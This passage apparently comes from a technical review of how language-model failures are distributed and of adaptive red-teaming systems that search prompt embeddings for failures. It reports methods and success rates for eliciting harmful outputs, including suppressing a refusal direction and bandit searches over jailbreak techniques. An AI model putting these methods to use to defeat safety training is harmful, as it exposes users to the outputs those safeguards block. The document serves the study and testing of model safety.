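These measurements all concern small perturbations, which Godfrey and colleagues describe as one narrow kind of input on which models fail. A developer may care more about ordinary variation, such as an object at an unusual angle, fog on a road or a change of lighting. The number of pixel directions is a poor guide to such failures, because a change controlled by a single setting, such as the object's angle, can involve many pixel directions.

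Suppose an image is a row of 224 black pixels with two white dots, and a model fails when the dots are next to each other. A single number, the gap between the dots, determines the outcome. In terms of the pixel values, the simplest formula for the score is

x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₂₂₃x₂₂₄,

and the gradients of this function span all 224 directions. A linear method such as CAB-LP would have to learn every one of them.

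Some ordinary changes move an image in a straight line. Raising the brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, so the direction is the same for all images as long as no pixel reaches its maximum. Fog roughly blends the image x with a uniform grey c, which moves the image along c − x, a direction that differs for each image.

A tester with a renderer can avoid the problem by searching over the renderer's settings. If a scene has ten settings for position, rotation, light and weather, d is 10, and every point the search selects gives a valid image. The tester can then run a Gaussian process or level-set search without a burn-in to find directions. The tester still has to measure whether the model's failures depend on two of those settings or all ten by varying the settings, for example one at a time around a known failure.

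## Whether language models fail along few prompt directions

Most research on directions in language models studies activations, the vectors each layer computes from its input, rather than prompt embeddings. A researcher with the model's weights can record activations, compare them between prompts and alter them. Some behaviours correspond to a few directions in activation space. But a red team chooses prompts, and a single direction in a late layer can correspond to many directions in the prompt embedding.

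### Refusal and harmfulness

In the best-known finding, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chatbot's activations largely governs whether the chatbot refuses a request, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. Suppressing that direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones, each made up of several directions and all their positive mixtures, in which every direction can have this effect. The same year, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, a model's activations still mark a request as harmful even though the model answers it.

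In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining hate speech to declining a question too vague to answer. For each kind, they averaged the model's activations on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and on 32 that don't, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for that kind. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

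If every pair of the 11 vectors had a cosine of 0.5, one shared direction would account for 6/11, or 55 percent, of their total squared length. Each of the ten remaining directions would account for about 4.5 percent, so reaching 95 percent would take the shared direction and nine others.

Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Suppressing the safety direction still left the model refusing roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. This suggests that the model's ordinary refusals depend on more than one direction, even though strengthening a single direction is enough to push it towards refusal.

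*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) examined harmfulness in Llama 3.1 8B with 55 linear probes, simple classifiers that each learn one direction. Each probe separated ten prompts about one kind of harm, such as employment scams, from ten harmless prompts. The 55 directions were nearly parallel. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of their total squared length.

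Part of this similarity may come from the data. The harmful prompts all came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so a probe could succeed partly by recognizing the dataset. The probes averaged 90 percent accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets but only 65 percent on prompts from two other datasets.

Shah and colleagues then removed all 55 directions from the activations in five layers. The share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts went from 89 to 91 percent, which is well within chance. The model's answers should have changed a great deal if it relied on those directions alone to recognize harm. They probably didn't because the activations carry information about harm along other directions too. When the researchers removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained, the new one was almost as accurate, at 87 percent on average.

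Shifting the activations along the dominant direction had a much larger effect and could make nearly all responses safe. A direction can therefore control a behaviour without being the only one that affects it, so nearly parallel probes don't put an upper limit on the effective dimension k, even within the activations.

### Factual and reasoning errors

Many failures are plain mistakes unrelated to refusal. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado and Hawthorne (2025) tested whether a model's activations after it reads a question, but before it starts answering, predict whether the answer will be correct. They used three families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A single direction learned from trivia questions also predicted success on other factual datasets, but it did poorly on mathematical reasoning questions.

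*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares how well linear probes and small neural networks predict a model's success from the same activations. Under standard decoding, the networks did little or no better. When GPT-OSS-20B used its highest reasoning setting, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and the network 0.76. (The AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5.) In that setting, some of the information about success doesn't lie along a single direction.

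Factual and reasoning errors also differ in how easily a tester can obtain a graded score. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) ranks candidate answers by the probability the model assigns to them. This worked well when the wrong answers were fluent sentences with one altered fact, but on reasoning benchmarks it was on average the weakest of the methods compared. A search guided by gradual changes in score could therefore use these probabilities more readily for factual errors than for reasoning errors.

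### From activations back to the prompt

Suppose that the expected failure score depends on only one direction v of a late layer's activations h(x), so that

r(x) = g(v·h(x)).

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇r(x) = g′(v·h(x)) · J(x)ᵀv,

where J(x) is the matrix of slopes of the activations with respect to the input. If h were linear, J would be the same everywhere, all gradients would be parallel and k would be 1. In a real network J changes with x, and the gradients can span as many directions as the input has numbers.

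A network with two layers and three inputs is enough to show this. The first layer squares each input, so h = (x₁², x₂², x₃²). The second takes the weighted sum

u = (2x₁² + 2x₂² + x₃²) / 3,

and the model fails when u exceeds 0.3.

| Input x | Activations h | u | Slopes of u with respect to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | (1.33, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | (−1.33, 0, 0) |
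| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.67 | (0, 1.33, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 | (0, 0, 0.67) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

In activation space, a flat plane separates failures from successes, and only the direction (2, 2, 1)/3 matters. In input space, the boundary is the surface of an ellipsoid, and the slopes span all three directions, so k is 3. With 768 inputs, k would be 768, although one direction would still be enough in activation space. The failure region also changes shape. The midpoint of two failing activation vectors always fails, but the midpoint of the failing inputs (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) is the origin, which is safe.

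Squares are a realistic choice because many language models contain units that multiply two weighted sums of their inputs. Word position also adds directions. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain name appears anywhere in a 20-token prompt. A late layer could represent this as a single number, but in the input each token has its own block of numbers. The name therefore affects different coordinates at each position, and the score depends on at least 20 perpendicular directions. An encoder that averages over the tokens reduces this effect, but because the encoder is also a nonlinear network, a straight direction in the tested model may not be straight in the encoder's embedding.

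There is some evidence that directions become clearer in later layers. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) plots the activations of prompts about pleasant and unpleasant events along the two directions of greatest variance. In the third layer, the two groups overlapped in all four models. In the last layer, they formed separate clusters in the two models whose activation vectors had more than 3,000 dimensions. A plot of two directions can miss a separation along a third, so the early layers may contain more structure than the plots show.

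The data dimension changes between layers as well. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates it from the token vectors of a prompt and finds that it peaks in the early to middle layers. A tester therefore can't assume that a measurement of either kind of dimension in one layer holds for the input.

According to *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), changing a model's input vectors directly and without restriction almost always produces a failure close to the starting point. Failures this common don't help identify which ordinary prompts fail.

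### Rewritten questions

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) followed the effect of a changed prompt through the layers of Qwen3-32B. They took 399 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly and used six types of published rewrites, such as adding an irrelevant detail or changing the emphasis of a sentence. The model answered 193 of the 2,394 rewritten questions incorrectly.

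They first used a linear approximation, estimating from the gradients at the middle layer how far each rewrite would shift the answer. Even from that layer, the estimate predicted failures poorly, with an AUROC of 0.683. Using only the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor on the original question gave an AUROC of 0.869.

A combination of three numbers worked much better: the lead, the distance between the activations for the original and the rewrite at layer 52 of 64, and the factor by which that distance grew by layer 54. Its AUROC was 0.953 on held-out questions and types of rewrite, although the layers were chosen using the same data. For Gemma 4 31B, with different layers, it was 0.910. On a second dataset, where only 15 of Qwen's answers changed from right to wrong, the combination did slightly worse than the lead alone (0.926 against 0.956).

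Three numbers can predict failure even if more than three directions are relevant, because a single number can depend on many coordinates. The distance between two activation vectors depends on thousands of them, just as u depends on all three inputs in the example above.

The score was useful for choosing tests. Hu and colleagues generated rewrites of 241 new questions and scored 25,691 of them without looking at the answers to the rewrites. Over three rounds, they kept the four highest-scoring rewrites of each question and asked for variations on them. The final selection failed 20.02 percent of the time, compared with 2.49 percent for a control group. The control group consisted of low-scoring rewrites, so this eightfold difference overstates the gain over random choice. The first selection, before any variations, already failed 12.55 percent of the time.

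Before looking at the answers, Hu and colleagues sorted the rewrites into 12 groups by the kind of change. None of the groups gave them a rule they could apply to other questions. Some were tied to particular content, and others mixed synonyms, changes of voice and general restructuring. The search found more failing cases but no new reusable family of prompts. These failures may have no common form in the wording, or the generator or the grouping method may have missed one.

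The directions inside the model were also specific to each case. In a later experiment with 37 failures, Hu and colleagues measured how one component's output differed between the original question and its rewrite. Using this difference to correct the failing run restored the right answer in 16 of them. Corrections borrowed from other questions with the same answer letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random corrections worked in none of 148.

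The failures also depended on the order of the answer options. Of the 32 rewrites involved, 28 failed in only one of four orders, and none failed in all four. A rewrite that fails in one order out of four has an expected failure score of 0.25 if the order is random. A tester who keeps the order fixed will see a score near 0 or 1 and may wrongly attribute a failure to the wording.

### A map with two chosen axes

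*Manifold of Failure* maps each prompt by how indirectly it makes its request, from plain to metaphorical, and by how much authority the speaker claims, from none to that of an administrator or expert. A language model rates both traits from 0 to 1, and a 25-by-25 grid divides the map into 625 cells. Starting from 100 prompts, a program sent 15,000 queries to each tested model, repeatedly changing a stored prompt to fill or improve the cells. Two judge models scored the answers in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score counted.

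| Tested model | Filled cells | Cells scoring above 0.5 | Average of the filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

Nearly the whole explored map was a failure region for Llama-3-8B. For GPT-OSS-20B, failing and safe cells were interspersed. GPT-5-Mini never exceeded the threshold, but its highest score was exactly 0.50 and its filled cells averaged 0.47. With a threshold of 0.4, at least 70 percent of those cells would therefore count as failures.

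These maps are two-dimensional because the study chose two axes. Any set of prompts would produce a two-dimensional picture, however many properties affected the score. Keeping only the worst prompt in each cell also hides the other properties. For Llama-3-8B, 15,000 queries over 394 filled cells is about 38 per cell. Suppose that 7 percent of prompts fail for reasons unrelated to either trait. If the queries were spread evenly, the chance of at least one failure in a cell would be

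1 − 0.93³⁸ ≈ 0.94,

which is the share that the study found. The map therefore can't distinguish a model whose failures depend on these two traits from one whose failures have nothing to do with them. To tell the two apart, a tester could hold both traits fixed, vary everything else and see whether the scores change. The study itself concedes that the true failure region probably has more dimensions.

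The pattern on a map also depends on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, the PAIR attack filled 395 cells with the same budget and found high scores in only 73 of them.

Some of the detail may come from the rating scale. The study reports narrow low-scoring bands for Llama-3-8B at authority levels of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, and suggests that the model recognizes authority in discrete steps. But rounding could produce similar bands without any change in the tested model's behaviour, because a rater that answers in multiples of 0.05 never uses the nearby cells from 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80.

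### Grouping failures

Other researchers collect failures first and then look for structure. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups failures in an embedding space. Embeddings of the prompts alone tend to group failures by topic, which mixes different kinds of error, so the system embeds each prompt along with information about the error. The resulting groups are more useful to a developer, but a tester can't compute such an embedding for an untried prompt, because the error is not yet known.

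*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail on them, using 18 models and 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model failed. Grouping the tasks by meaning alone left 45 percent of them outside any group, while grouping them mainly by failure pattern, with a small weight on meaning, left out 3 percent. There were 25 groups, most of which combined tasks from different benchmarks, such as factual questions and programming exercises.

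Some evidence suggests that tasks group better by failure pattern than by meaning, but it is imperfect. More than half of the results were missing, and Saban replaced them with each model's average, which could make some tasks look more alike than they are. Grouping by failure pattern alone left 20 percent of the tasks in no group.

The groups can reduce the number of queries needed to rank a new model's weaknesses. Saban built them from 17 models and used them to choose 50 tasks for the eighteenth. The resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 with the full ranking, where 1 means the same order. With 50 random tasks, the correlation was 0.34. The advantage nearly disappeared at 500 tasks, where the correlation was 0.82 using the groups and 0.80 using random tasks.

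The number of groups gives little information about k. The centres of 25 groups could lie along one direction or span as many as 24. A single group could also extend along hundreds of directions.

### Failure scores over prompt embeddings

No published study appears to have measured the effective dimension of a language model's failure score over prompt embeddings. Cai and colleagues made the closest measurement of gradients, estimating about 250 dimensions, but they measured the loss on ordinary tasks and used prompts of random tokens.

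One result looks like evidence that language models fail along few prompt directions. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) reduces the embeddings of 5,000 mathematics questions to four coordinates that separate the questions by difficulty. The separation scored 0.855, where 1 means perfectly separated groups, compared with about zero for the 32 or 64 directions of greatest variance.

But the number four comes from the method. Linear discriminant analysis produces at most one coordinate fewer than there are labels, and the questions have five difficulty levels. The study also measured the separation on the same questions it used to find the coordinates. Because the encoder's full embedding has 4,096 numbers, a linear fit to 5,000 questions would explain about 82 percent of the variance even if the labels were random. Difficulty is also a property of the question, and a given model may still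 get a hard question right.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) estimates how strongly each of 275 prompts, in each of nine languages, tends to cause safety failures beyond what other factors predict. Language and harm category together explained only 8.2 percent of the variance in these estimates. Directions in an embedding could explain more, since they can capture differences between prompts in the same category.

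Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran the closest test of that idea in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 of the 4,923 prompts that caused no failure in the first five runs (16 percent) caused at least one in the later 150.

The task was to predict which prompts these would be, using only the results of the five-run test. Most of the predictors used an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and some added 35 simple features of the text, such as its length. Broadwater and Broadwater tested the predictors on prompts with different intents from those they were trained on, so that near-copies couldn't inflate the results. The table shows how many times more failing prompts there were in each method's top tenth than in a random tenth.

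| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Similarity to the five most similar known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Decision trees | 2.54 | 1.87 |

Failures are therefore partly predictable from the prompt, and nearby prompts tend to behave alike. This supports the smoothness assumption behind a search over embeddings, but it isn't evidence of a small k, because a method based on neighbours can work even when every direction matters, if there are enough similar prompts to compare. The properties that predict failure also differ between models, since length was a useful guide for Gemma but worse than random choice for Qwen.

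Logistic regression is the more informative comparison because it ranks prompts by their position along a single direction. If failures became steadily more likely along one direction, and there were enough data to find it, no other method could rank the prompts better. For Qwen, decision trees and both neighbour methods did considerably better, which is weak evidence that one direction is not enough. The regression had to estimate 1,059 weights when only 771 prompts had failed in the first five runs, so it may have missed a single relevant direction even if one exists. The automated judge also agreed with a human on only 80 percent of a sample of responses.

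## Adaptive red-teaming systems that search over prompt embeddings

Most points in embedding space don't correspond to any prompt, so a program that searches there has to choose from a pool of existing prompts, edit known prompts, or generate new text whose embedding is near the point it selects.

### From a point back to a prompt

When the search selects from a pool of prompts, every point it can choose already has a prompt, but it can't find a fault that no prompt in the pool triggers. Enlarging the pool improves coverage slowly. If prompts lie near a set of dimension m, the typical distance between neighbours in a pool of M prompts shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/m). Halving that distance takes 2^m times as many prompts, which is about a million times as many for m = 20.

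Editing prompts lets a search reach further, because a 20-word prompt with 40 possible replacements for each word has about 73 million versions that differ from it in at most three words. Most of these versions are close to the original in embedding space, but their scores may be very different. Lee and colleagues give examples in which replacing three words or fewer turned a harmless reply into an offensive one. Jumps like this mean that a small edit can produce a failure, but they also make the original prompt's score a poor guide to its neighbours' scores.

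The most direct way to turn a point in embedding space into a prompt is to reconstruct the text from it. Elaasar and Lopes's networks exactly reconstructed at most a quarter of short instructions, even though the embeddings came from real texts. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, instead has a language model read several prompts from the target region and write another like them. The search can then reach any prompt the model would write, but the new prompt may land some distance from the target.

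ProEval records each score at the new prompt's position in embedding space, while Adaptive Instruction Composition, the system of Zymet and colleagues, records it at the position of the texts used in the generator's instructions. The same instructions can produce different prompts with different scores, which adds noise to the search. This noise averages out over repeated tests, unlike the differences that an encoder discards.

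### Bayesian red teaming, step by step

Lee and colleagues' Bayesian red teaming, from 2023, is the simplest of these systems. The pool version works as follows:

1. Test 50 random prompts from the pool.
2. Select up to 1,000 of the prompts tested so far, spread widely over the embedding space. The cost of fitting a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of scores, so using all of them would be too slow.
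3. Fit the Gaussian process to their scores.
4. Calculate the expected improvement of every untested prompt, which is the average amount by which the model predicts it will beat a reference value.
5. From the 200 highest, pick ten that differ from one another and test them. Then return to step 2.

In step 3, the model assumes that the scores of two prompts x and y have a covariance proportional to

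exp(−(|x₁ − y₁|^ν / β₁ + … + |x_d − y_d|^ν / β_d)),

where ν controls smoothness and each βᵢ acts as a length scale for one number of the embedding. Like SAASBO, the system can therefore discover that only a few coordinates matter, but it can't pick out a single direction that mixes many of them.

The search doesn't maximize the failure score alone. It maximizes

score − λ · overlap,

where the overlap measures how many words and word pairs a prompt shares with the failures already found. The program can calculate the overlap from the text, so only the score needs a prediction. After each batch, it raises the weight λ by 1 percent if the failures found so far are too alike, and lowers λ by about 1 percent if they are more varied than the tester requires.

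Lee and colleagues also change the reference value, which a prompt's score must beat to count as an improvement. Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses the best score so far. They cap past scores at zero, the threshold for failure, before calculating the reference, so the search keeps collecting failures instead of looking for a single worst one. Suppose the best score is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.4 for another prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.2. That prompt will almost certainly cause a failure, but with the usual reference its expected improvement, leaving out the overlap, is only 0.0017. Capping past scores at zero raises it to 0.40.

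The editing version uses two Gaussian processes. The first predicts how high a score each prompt in the pool could reach after editing, and the program uses these predictions to choose a prompt. A language model then proposes up to 40 replacements for each word, and the program uses the second Gaussian process to select the most promising one. It repeats this until it has made three replacements. For a 20-word prompt, the program compares at most 2,400 versions and sends only the final edited prompt to the tested model.

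### A prior learned from other models

Bayesian red teaming starts with no information about the tested model. ProEval initially uses the scores of earlier models, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

Suppose that N earlier models have answered the same questions. Let yᵢ(x) be the score of model i on question x and m(x) the average over the models. ProEval uses m(x) as its first prediction for a new model, and sets the covariance between two questions to

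k(x, x′) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σᵢ (yᵢ(x) − m(x)) · (yᵢ(x′) − m(x′)).

This formula describes each question by N numbers, the deviations of the earlier models' scores from their average. The deviations add up to zero, so any N − 1 of them determine the remaining one. The covariance matrix therefore has rank at most N − 1, however many questions there are.

A made-up example with three earlier models shows the effect. A score of 1 is a failure, and the scores contain no noise.

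| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | First prediction for a new model | Prediction after it fails A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new model's failure on A exceeds the first prediction by 0.33. The covariance between A and D is half the variance of A, so the prediction for D rises by half of that 0.33, to 0.5. Testing D as well would determine every prediction, because the matrix has rank 2. Huang and colleagues used 16 models, so predictions for any one of them could draw on at most 15 earlier models. The matrix for their 1,603 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, therefore has a rank of at most 14.

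This low-dimensional assumption, which the system learns from data, is different from assuming a small effective dimension k. It limits only how a new model can differ from earlier ones, so a model's failures could depend on hundreds of embedding directions and still satisfy it. The limit of N − 1 also isn't evidence of real structure, since it would hold even if all the scores were random.

Evidence has to come from the accuracy of the predictions. Huang and colleagues used this covariance to estimate each model's average failure rate after testing 1 percent of a benchmark. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimates were more accurate than random sampling on all nine benchmarks. On StrategyQA, the error after 16 tests was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random sampling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much older than most of the other models, the estimates were less accurate than random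 sampling on four of seven benchmarks. An average can also be accurate when individual predictions are wrong, because the errors can cancel.

Every earlier model passed question E, so its deviations are all zero and the system predicts with certainty that the new model will pass. Results on other questions cannot change that prediction, and a search for likely failures will never select E. With this covariance, a red team that relies on the search will miss any new fault that affects only questions every earlier model passed.

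### Writing new tests from likely failures

The covariance built from scores also can't describe a newly written prompt, because no earlier model has answered it. For new prompts, ProEval instead calculates the covariance from the distance between text embeddings, which doesn't limit its rank to N − 1. All of ProEval's reported failure-discovery results use embeddings, so they don't test the low-rank assumption.

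To search the failure region, which Huang and colleagues call a superlevel set, ProEval considers only prompts that satisfy

μ + βσ ≥ h,

where h is the failure threshold, μ the predicted score, σ its standard deviation and β a setting that the tester chooses. Among these prompts, it selects the one with the largest σ. Take a threshold of 0.5 and three prompts with predictions of 0.80 ± 0.10, 0.55 ± 0.10 and 0.20 ± 0.20. If β is 0, the third prompt is out of the running and the others tie. If β is 1.96, the third prompt qualifies and wins because its prediction is the most uncertain. Unlike the straddle rule for mapping a boundary, this rule gives no extra weight to prompts near the threshold.

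The simplest version of ProEval tests prompts from a pool. A second version shows the best candidates to a generator, which looks for what they have in common and writes a harder test. The generator tends to copy its examples too closely, so if the examples are about counting apples, the new tests usually are too.

A third version counters this by choosing a topic separately, with a bandit algorithm that treats each topic as an arm. The generator then applies the pattern of the likely failures to that topic.

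### Bandits over styles and combinations

In some systems, a bandit chooses which instructions a generator receives. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) uses ten writing styles, such as slang and technical language, and trains a separate add-on to the generator for each style without querying the tested model. During testing, the bandit picks a style, the generator writes a prompt in it, and a judge scores the tested model's reply. One version of the bandit adds a bonus for styles that have had few tries. Another picks the best style so far 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise.

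This search needs no embedding because the ten arms are separate, and a result for one style gives no information about the others. An ordinary bandit algorithm with K arms has a worst-case regret of about √(Kn) after n queries, so with ten arms and 1,000 queries the worst-case average regret is about 0.1 per query.

Zymet and colleagues have far more options, 672 million in all, because each instruction pairs one of about 50,500 requests with one of about 13,300 techniques. If every pair were a separate arm, √(Kn) after 10,000 queries would be 2.6 million, far more than the number of queries, so the guarantee would be vacuous. The bandit has to apply what it learns from one pair to similar pairs, which is why the system uses embeddings.

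Ten numbers represent each text, so each pair has 20. In every round, the program draws 500 random pairs, and a small neural network with 2,201 weights predicts a score and an uncertainty for each. For each pair, the program then draws a random value from a normal distribution with the predicted score as its mean and the uncertainty as its spread, and uses the pair with the highest value. A setting for the spread controls how much the search explores.

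### Gains over random choice

The next table compares adaptive and random selection at an equal number of queries. In each row, both methods select from the same material and use the same generator, if there is one.

| System | Tested model | Queries | Failures, random choice | Failures, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, pool of 1 million | BlenderBot-3B | 20,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% |
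| Lee and colleagues, pool of 63,000 everyday conversations | BlenderBot-3B | 20,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, pool of StrategyQA questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 per run | 17.3% | 48.0% |
| Huang and colleagues, new mathematics questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 per run | 6.3% | 27.7% |
| Ziakas and colleagues, ten styles | Llama 3.1 8B | 104 | 55.8% | 58.7% |
| Zymet and colleagues, more exploration | Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 8.8% | 15.5% |
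| Zymet and colleagues, less exploration | Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 8.8% | 45.0% |

The second row understates how well the search worked, because the pool limited how many failures it could find. If 2.8 percent of the 63,000 prompts cause failures, the pool contains about 1,760 such prompts, so no method could have exceeded a failure rate of about 9 percent in 20,000 queries without repeating prompts. The search found about 1,400, or four-fifths of the total.

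The editing version isn't subject to that limit and reached 41.3 percent with the same pool. With the pool of a million, 39.1 percent of its queries caused failures, or about 7,800. The best alternative, a language model fine-tuned on failing prompts from the pool, reached 12.0 percent, less than a third of the editing version's rate. It did so despite a large advantage, since its training used the tested model's replies to the entire pool, which took a million extra queries. But none of the compared methods edits prompts at random, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the edits well and how much from editing at all.

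The 2.9-point difference for Ziakas and colleagues' bandit amounts to three of 104 test instructions, which could easily be due to chance. Their higher success rates are based on ten tries at each instruction, and repeated tries would raise the rate under any method of choosing styles. Against GPT-4o, for example, the version with the exploration bonus succeeded on 29.8 percent of instructions with one try and 93.3 percent with ten. Ten independent tries, each with a 29.8 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once 97 percent of the time.

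A search can cause more failures while covering fewer different requests. With less exploration, Zymet and colleagues' bandit caused 4,500 failures in Llama 3 70B, about five times as many as random choice, but these involved only 1,052 different requests, compared with 864 for random choice. The version that explored more caused 1,552 failures and covered 1,321 requests. A developer who wants to know which kinds of request need attention would probably prefer the version that explored more.

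ProEval's versions show a similar trade-off between failure rate and diversity. Choosing from the StrategyQA pool gave the highest failure rate, 48.0 percent, but the failures were more alike than those from any other method. Their diversity score, which combines the spread of topics and embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54. New questions written from likely failures had a failure rate of 40.3 percent and a diversity score of 0.71. Adding the topic bandit lowered the failure rate to 26.0 percent and raised the score to 0.74.

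### What the prior and the generator contribute

Simple prior knowledge can work as well as the search. Lee and colleagues also tested a method that ranks the prompts in a pool by a classifier's offensiveness rating of the prompt alone, then tests the top 20,000 without adapting to the replies. On a pool of 500,000 prompts that the language model OPT-66B wrote, this ranking reached 41.5 percent, while the Gaussian process without the classifier's rating reached 11.4 percent. The ranking also did better on two of the other four pools. It did best where the classifier's rating of a prompt predicted the failure score well; the correlation was 0.46 on the OPT-66B pool but only 0.24 on the pool of a million.

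When Lee and colleagues gave the Gaussian process the classifier's rating as an additional input, the share of its chosen prompts that caused failures on the OPT-66B pool rose to 52.5 percent, 11 percentage points higher than with the ranking alone. On the ConvAI2 pool, where 1.1 percent of randomly chosen prompts caused failures, the search did not improve on the ranking.

Some of these failures reflect the judge more than the tested model, because the judge scores the prompt and reply together and an offensive prompt can raise the score even if the reply is mild. Lee and colleagues repeated two of the experiments after removing prompts that the classifier rated offensive. On the pool of a million, editing then reached 15.6 percent, against 5.4 percent for the best alternative, so most of its relative advantage remained.

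They also asked people to check 500 tests from each of three methods on ConvAI2. People found 186 failures among the edited prompts and 48 for each of the two generation methods, but agreed with only 58 percent of the failures the judge marked among the edited prompts.

For ProEval, the most useful control keeps the generator and its instructions but replaces the selected examples with random ones. This lowered the failure rate from 40.3 to 22.3 percent on new StrategyQA-style questions and from 27.7 to 6.3 percent on mathematics questions, so the gain comes at least partly from how the examples are selected. But the selection uses both earlier models' results and feedback from the tested model, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A further control could help separate them by showing the generator the questions that most earlier models failed and ignoring the tested model's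 answers.

Another control gave the generator no examples. With Gemini 3 Pro as the generator, its StrategyQA-style questions caused Gemini 2.5 Flash to fail 30.3 percent of the time, more than the 26.0 percent for the topic bandit with unmodified embeddings. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe their methods as consistently better than random baselines. With five other generators, unguided questions caused failures only 6.5 to 15.1 percent of the time, and every guided version did much better.

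The choice of generator still strongly affected the guided versions. With embeddings that the system had tuned on earlier results, the topic bandit's failure rate on these questions ranged from 24.6 percent with Gemma 3 27B to 43.2 percent with GPT-5.

A generator can also answer its own question incorrectly. Huang and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered eight incorrectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of those, so the automatic comparison would have missed those failures. The reported rates are therefore more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

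In Ziakas and colleagues' system, most of the gain comes from training the generator. With an untrained generator and random styles, 38.5 percent of attempts succeeded. Training alone raised this to 55.8 percent, and the bandit alone to 50.9 percent. The bandit seems more useful when the generator is weak, perhaps because the untrained generator handles some styles much better than others. Zymet and colleagues use the same generator for random and adaptive choice, so the gains in their rows of the table come from choosing the combinations adaptively.

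### The number of dimensions

None of these comparisons measures the effective dimension k. Lee and colleagues used one sentence encoder throughout and did not test the effect of its embedding dimension. They don't report the fitted length scales, which would show whether the Gaussian process relied on a few coordinates or on nearly all of them. Like Broadwater and Broadwater's neighbour methods, their search could succeed even if every direction mattered.

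Zymet and colleagues varied the size of their network's input, including the number of dimensions they kept for each text, and list input size among the three factors with the most influence on performance. But they reduce the embeddings with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together and can bend the space to do so. The ten numbers it produces for each text therefore generally don't correspond to ten directions in the original 768-dimensional space. A good result with ten would suggest either that the data has a low dimension or only that a rough grouping of texts by subject is enough.

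The arrangement of the points matters, as well as their number of dimensions. Zymet and colleagues also tested the choice of encoder, comparing their usual one, which was trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, with BERT, which was not. With everything else the same, the search learned faster and reached a higher success rate with the usual encoder. This result fits the smoothness assumption.

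Huang and colleagues reduced their embeddings to 16 dimensions in one experiment and compared several embedding models in another, where stronger models tended to give better results. Both experiments tested estimates of average performance. Embedding models differ in much more than their number of dimensions, so the comparison can't show how many directions the failures depend on.

### Warm starts in practice

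A known failure can, in theory, let a search skip the long burn-in, but a team is more likely to have results from other models. Zymet and colleagues trained their bandit on one model for 10,000 queries, then ran it on another for 5,000 queries without further learning. The table shows the results for the version with less exploration.

| New model | Random choice | Bandit trained on the other model | Bandit trained on the new model |
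|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

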